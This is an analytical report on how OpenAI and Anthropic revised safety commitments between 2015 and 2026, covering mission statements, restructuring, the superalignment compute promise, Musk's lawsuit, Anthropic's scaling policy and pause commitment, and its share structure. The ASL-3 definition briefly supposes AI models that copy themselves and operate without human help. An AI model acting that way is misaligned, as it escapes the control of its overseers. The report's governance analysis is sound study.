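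Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, wrote that OpenAI was making profit a higher priority than safety. OpenAI said it had rephrased its mission and still planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal," it said.

The history of the wording partly supports OpenAI. The new mission line is almost the same as the one in the 2018 Charter, so the company did not invent a weaker mission in 2025. But the Charter's next sentence is about building "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax filing has no such sentence. Dropping a word is also weak evidence of how carefully a company tests its models. Ebrahim argued more convincingly that the boards would be harder to hold accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it.

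### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) published five new principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Most of the text is about giving as many people as possible access to powerful AI, so that a few companies do not end up controlling it. Altman argued that such wide access required huge amounts of computing infrastructure, which was why OpenAI was buying so much while its revenue was still relatively small.

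The Charter's promise to stop competing is missing. In the closest passage, Altman predicted periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is broader than the Charter's promise in one respect, because it could apply whichever lab was ahead. But Altman did not say what would trigger this cooperation, and OpenAI would not have to give up its own project.

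| Text | Safety | Money | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 2015 | Spread AI as widely as is safely possible | No need to generate a return | Collaborate freely |
| Charter, 2018 | Do the research needed to make AGI safe | Raise substantial resources, but minimise conflicts of interest | Stop competing and assist a careful project close to AGI |
| Tax filings for 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that safely benefits humanity | No need to generate a return | Not mentioned |
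| Tax filing for 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Principles, 2026 | Make safe systems and help society to adapt | Build infrastructure and lower the cost of AI | Collaborate when serious problems need solving |

Desmarais concluded from this omission, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. OpenAI had also agreed with California's attorney general in 2025 that the company would publish the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission.

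OpenAI therefore had two statements of principle, and only one contained the promise. Altman wrote that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". But he did not mention the Charter, and readers could not tell which statement the company would follow if the two conflicted.

Altman did give a general reason for revising principles. He wrote that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and had to be ready to change its positions as it learned more. His example was GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had once been nervous about releasing in full. Altman now considers that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to release systems in stages and learn from how people use them.

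### From capped profits to ordinary shares

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it did so to expand its research and bring its products to more people.

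The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also managed the business. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, but its rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped write the statement.

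In late 2024, OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. Gioino reported that this investment would turn into debt unless the company restructured so that investors could own shares without a cap. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business and that the nonprofit become a separate charity working on areas such as health care and education. In a later statement, OpenAI said restructuring would help it "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission".

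State officials had a say because OpenAI was a nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked on it with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Charities and labour leaders also petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

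In May 2025, OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. The change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table compares the three arrangements, using Not For Private Gain's analysis.

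| Feature | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond that of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19%, with no caps | 26%, plus a warrant |
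| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair argued that the foundation could spend more on its charitable work as the company grew more valuable. That work would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks.

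Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. If it becomes an ordinarily successful technology company, 26% of it is probably worth far more than the old 2% stake. But the founders had prepared for AGI producing extraordinary profits, and in that case everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The foundation has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the warrant or the old caps for outsiders to compare them.

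Another problem with the warrant, according to Not For Private Gain, is that it rewards the foundation for very fast growth, while the foundation's board also has to decide when OpenAI should slow down for safety.

### What control the foundation kept

The foundation owns about a quarter of the company's shares, but it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Without the foundation's support, they would need about nine-tenths of the shares it does not own, and the foundation would still choose the replacements. Gioino therefore confused ownership with control in describing the foundation as having given up 74% of its control.

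The two attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to object. The most important is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests in such decisions.

The conditions also protect the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

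OpenAI's arrangement avoids two weaknesses in the Ben & Jerry's contract. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission in its certificate or to weaken the foundation's rights, so it cannot change these rules on its own, as Magnum did. Attorneys general can also go to court, whereas the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could not sue on their company's behalf. But the foundation could agree to change the mission or weaken its own rights. It would have to give California 21 days' notice, but the agreement does not require California's consent.

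The foundation's independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance", and it agreed that within a year one more director would serve only on the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their separate duties. A director who has approved a product for commercial reasons may still find it hard to judge whether the same product serves the mission.

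Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nonprofit's board showed that it could act when it removed Altman in November 2023, but its decision did not last. OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked about safeguards for the foundation's independence, according to KPBS (2025).

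Not For Private Gain took a more mixed view, saying that the nonprofit had lost a great deal compared with the 2019 structure but that the result was a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It suggested checking whether OpenAI gives the safety committee full-time staff, since part-time directors can hardly supervise thousands of employees alone. It also asked OpenAI to publish a September 2024 document that defines the committee's powers, and to explain how it would carry out the promise to stop and assist.

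### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to find, within four years, ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

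These percentages are hard to compare with the promise, partly because OpenAI never specified how it would count the 20%. The promise covered a fixed amount, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company kept buying chips. If its computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total by mid-2024 and 2.5% by mid-2026. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of it towards the end of the four years. So a small share in the first year would not by itself prove that OpenAI had broken its promise.

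The refused requests are better evidence, because even a company that meant to provide the computing power later would have had little reason to turn down a team using so much less than its share. Fortune's sources may have had grievances, but there were several, and they had worked with or near the team.

OpenAI later said that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company, and that it was keeping its commitment. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the new team and promised the computing power to its effort in the same passage. This broader reading also makes the promise much harder to check, because many kinds of work could count as safety work and OpenAI decides which to include.

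Leike resigned the same month the team closed, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) listed at least eight more departures by August. OpenAI moved the superalignment work into its wider research (Goldman, 2024).

In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. It then broke up its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, less than two years after creating it, and described this as routine reorganisation.

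Once OpenAI had spread the superalignment researchers across other groups, outsiders could not easily tell how much computing power their work received. A separate team has a leader, a budget and a list of members, and outsiders can ask what happened to each. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, though, and safety researchers who work beside the people building a product may even influence it more than a separate department would.

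### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in February 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated money for its intended purpose. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He had given OpenAI $38 million or $44 million, depending on the account. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove both men and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

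OpenAI argued that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers said Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, had supported a for-profit subsidiary in 2017 as long as he controlled it, and had sued only after starting a competitor, xAI.

In the founding announcement, OpenAI's founders wrote that "we believe the goal and the structure are right", and they presented freedom from financial obligations as the reason OpenAI could concentrate on the public good. Although they did not write that the structure was permanent, a donor in 2015 could reasonably have expected the lab to stay a nonprofit.

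Litigation made private papers public, as it had with Philip Morris. The most damaging for OpenAI was a journal entry Brockman wrote in November 2017. In it, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, he acknowledged that the founders could not credibly say they were committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial.

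The entry suggests that at least one founder saw a conflict between what they were telling people and what they were considering. But it dates from two years after the launch, so it is weak evidence that anyone was insincere in 2015. Someone who had believed in the nonprofit and was uncomfortable about leaving it could equally have written it. Brockman could have believed in the mission in 2015 and still had a strong financial reason to reinterpret it later, given his large stake in the company.

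Other testimony was mostly about whether Altman could be trusted. Sutskever said he had spent months collecting evidence of what he called a pattern of deception, and five witnesses described Altman as dishonest. Altman admitted he had "told the occasional lie". None of this establishes what he intended when he helped found OpenAI. Musk's motives did not look purely charitable either. The evidence about 2017 suggests he objected less to a for-profit company than to one he did not control. Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of his children, did not support his account of the founding commitments.

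On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Musk said he had understood only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, how far OpenAI had moved from its mission. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public knowledge since 2019. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

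The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing. They made no finding on whether a charitable trust had existed, whether anyone had breached it, or what Musk's motives were. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

OpenAI won in court by showing that it had made the important changes publicly, which also partly answers the accusation that it hid them. But public changes can still break a promise, and the court did not decide whether these did.

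Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He argued that the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal may be difficult because the jury decided a question of fact and the judge saw substantial evidence for its answer, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

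The verdict also left open whether donors can sue when a nonprofit lab turns commercial. State authorities usually enforce charitable trusts, and California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's case. Bonta and Jennings can still act if OpenAI breaks the 2025 conditions, and Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

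## Anthropic's commitment to pause, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI. Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop building more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It made this promise on 19 September 2023 in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. In February 2026 it gave up most of the promise.

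### How the first policy worked

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, then Anthropic's main model, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to make a catastrophe more likely. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic counted thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as a catastrophe.

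Each level had two kinds of safeguard. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model. It could then let people use the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed about six times more effective compute to reach the next level. If that estimate was right, a model that passed one round of tests could not become dangerous before the next round.

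After a warning, Anthropic was to follow these steps:

1. If it already had the security measures for the next level, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If it did not, it would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and continue.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
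5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete it.

In the central sentence, in bold type on the second page, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of new models, hold back their release, or both, if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Scaling here meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

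### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but made the testing more flexible. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully followed the first version. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version allowed six months between rounds and dropped the fixed margin, which Anthropic said nobody yet knew how to measure with confidence.

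Version 2.0 also changed when Anthropic could loosen its rules because of competitors. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their analysis of the latest rewrite. The 2023 text had let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

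In March 2025, the opening summary of version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But that version dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. In May, version 2.2 excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into use that same month.

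### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep full records of its AI development and systematically check its models' behaviour. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections for AI that could help a science graduate make an existing type of chemical or biological weapon.

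| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Effect of careless competitors | None, except in an extreme emergency | May justify lower safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Promised | Promised in broad terms | Mostly recommended to the whole industry |

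Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it has decided to continue. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those models could pose significantly greater risks than its public ones.

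Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix on competitors contains the only remaining duties to delay.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
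- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither case covers a careless competitor close behind Anthropic, the situation the company gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that situation, Anthropic may go ahead even if it thinks the overall risk is high. If its argument for going ahead depends largely on other developers' models being dangerous too, it must explain this in a Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to guard the company's mission, must approve that report.

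Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.1, of April 2026, clarified that the company could also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to Anthropic. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 mainly redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, of July 2026, requires Anthropic to show the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff. It was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page.

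### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one lab stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

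Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. It added that the American government had moved slowly and that a single company might find it impossible to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

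The main argument assumes that competitors would carry on much as before if Anthropic stopped. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. Continuing also affects competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices.

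Any lab could make the same argument. If they all did, none would pause, even if every lab would prefer that they all paused. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors partly answers this, because other labs could promise the same. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about every leading competitor's precautions, and one careless lab would release it from the promise.

### What Anthropic knew in 2023

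Anthropic had expected competition. It was founded on the argument that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers far behind. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic later said it had recognised in 2023 that one company would probably find the strictest safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it needed those safeguards. There was some basis for that hope, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". So Anthropic foresaw the difficulty but not how little help it would get. It could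 still have made the promise conditional from the start, as it partly did a year later.

The 2023 policy allowed the board to make changes after consulting the Trust, but little in it suggested this one. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental". The emergency clause does not fit a situation where an ordinary commercial competitor has weaker safeguards, and using it would have required consulting governments.

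The clause added in 2024 comes closer to version 3.0. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it applied when another developer reached a threshold first and the extra risk from Anthropic was small. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to reach a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. His denial is easier to defend if one compares version 3.0 with version 2 than with the original policy.

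### How the promise won trust

Anthropic presented its commitment to pause as evidence that it was serious. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, it called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It also described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting".

Some employees were just as firm. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. According to Habryka, some said the company was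 ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Habryka is a critic recalling private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, supports part of his account. Thomas said that many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the policy's original text, had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and accepted a share of the blame, though he thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context. He also said the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about safety. Mowshowitz compared the episode with an earlier one, in which Anthropic did little to correct the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities.

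Thomas said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, two months before version 2.1 repeated the public commitment. This doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Mowshowitz heard that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But Anthropic could have told the public earlier that it was having doubts.

### Two verdicts on the rewrite

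Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, then became more positive. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the clause about competitors when the time came, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They also reported the argument that the old policy had discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

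They still had reservations, arguing that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They also argued that the company could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

They worried less than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That is a reasonable ground for accepting the change, but it also suggests that the original promise was worth less than Anthropic had led the British government to believe.

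Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was much better than breaking the promise quietly just before a release. But he argued that people had relied on the promise when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and that good reasons for breaking it did not undo the harm. Future promises, from Anthropic or any other lab, would now be harder to believe. He also expected goals to restrain the company less than promises had, since the main penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is that people get angry.

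Anthropic's own account of the old policy supports that last concern. The company said the RSP had worked as a "forcing function" because staff had to treat safeguards as requirements for launching models, and that this had pushed them to build better filters against requests for help with weapons. Missing a goal on the Roadmap, however, does not stop a launch.

So far, though, Anthropic has met several of its goals. It launched its security research projects by April 2026. In October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic chose these goals and judged the results itself, but it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would meet the second.

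Mowshowitz initially had doubts about the Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August 2026 edition, he wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic was disclosing a lot it did not have to, "some of it rather alarming".

Outside reviewers have also found faults. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that in the first report's section on automated research, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. METR is not a complete outsider, because it advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals, but it still criticised the company publicly.

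### The threshold met in November 2026

The threshold for automating AI research is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, if automation is plausibly the cause and the progress seems likely to accelerate further.

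Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied effective compute by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81. In July 2026 Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet by specifying that it would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

Four months later, Anthropic said in the documents for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of those documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. It declared the threshold met on 10 November, judging by its overall pace and by "what we expect from future models", not by the performance of its current models. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in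 Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The day before that filing, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall pace rather than a single model.

METR had already suggested that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months earlier. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97, just under that, from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

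Outsiders can check little of this. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision depends on.

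Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The duty to delay when ahead might apply if Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, but only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other duty applies only if all competitors that will soon have such a model are careful. Meeting the threshold does trigger the company's own list of plans, including the security research, the records of AI development and outside review of its reports. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

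The first policy would probably have required more. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model able to greatly boost a malicious AI developer's research would belong to ASL-4. As it approached building such a model, Anthropic would have had to stop training until it had defined ASL-4 and put the required security in place. It warned that this guess might change, so it is unclear exactly which capabilities would have required a pause under the old rules.

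Amodei now wants governments to help set the pace of AI development. In his November essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

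## Anthropic's stock market listing and the dispute over its safety reputation

The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group of seven who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research and helped build GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. Some of the former employees who spoke to Nolan said Dario had also clashed personally with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. This is compatible with a dispute over safety, since people often get on badly with colleagues whose judgement they distrust.

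Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Many early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good and whose members came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. They joined a company that planned to build the technology they feared. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's reason from Claude's constitution, a document about how Anthropic's models should behave. The constitution describes the company as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

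The bet assumes that Anthropic's work does little to hasten powerful AI. But a new lab run by people who had built GPT-3 could speed up its development by giving OpenAI a strong competitor. The danger would be smaller if Anthropic studied advanced models without releasing anything better than its competitors had, and some of its early supporters thought this was the plan.

### The frontier dispute

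Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, reportedly left a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier of AI with a launch. Others in the AI safety community had a similar impression.

Anthropic came closest to putting this in writing in its 2023 essay on AI safety. It said it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In these passages, Anthropic explained its past decisions but made no promise about later models.

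In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on most common tests. Some people accused the company of breaking its word. Anthropic clearly does not stay behind its competitors now. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Thompson wrote that the model made other companies' models feel "small and dumb".

It is harder to hold a company to an impression than to a promise, because nobody has agreed on what the impression means. Moskovitz and Amodei could have meant different things by "frontier", and might have disagreed about whether matching a competitor's model counts as advancing it. Listeners also tend to hear what they hope to hear. But someone who knows that others are relying on a mistaken belief, and who benefits from it, ought to correct them. Anthropic probably benefited, since people worried about AI would have been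 more willing to fund it or work there if they thought it would not speed up the race.

The public evidence is too thin to show that Anthropic broke a promise. It better supports Mowshowitz's milder complaint that the company did little to correct the impression. Anthropic could have settled the matter at any time by publishing a sentence about its plans.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic published the documents for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The documents create five classes of share, and the public can buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table shows the four classes that matter most for control.

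| Class | Held by | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects a majority of the board | None |

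Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders elect every director whom the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

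Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic put another 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, but they control just over half of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same share of the votes.

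At a market value of $1 trillion, each founder's stake is worth about $14 billion, and the fifth each would keep under the pledge would be nearly $3 billion. The pledge reduces the founders' financial incentive to put growth ahead of safety, but the incentive remains large.

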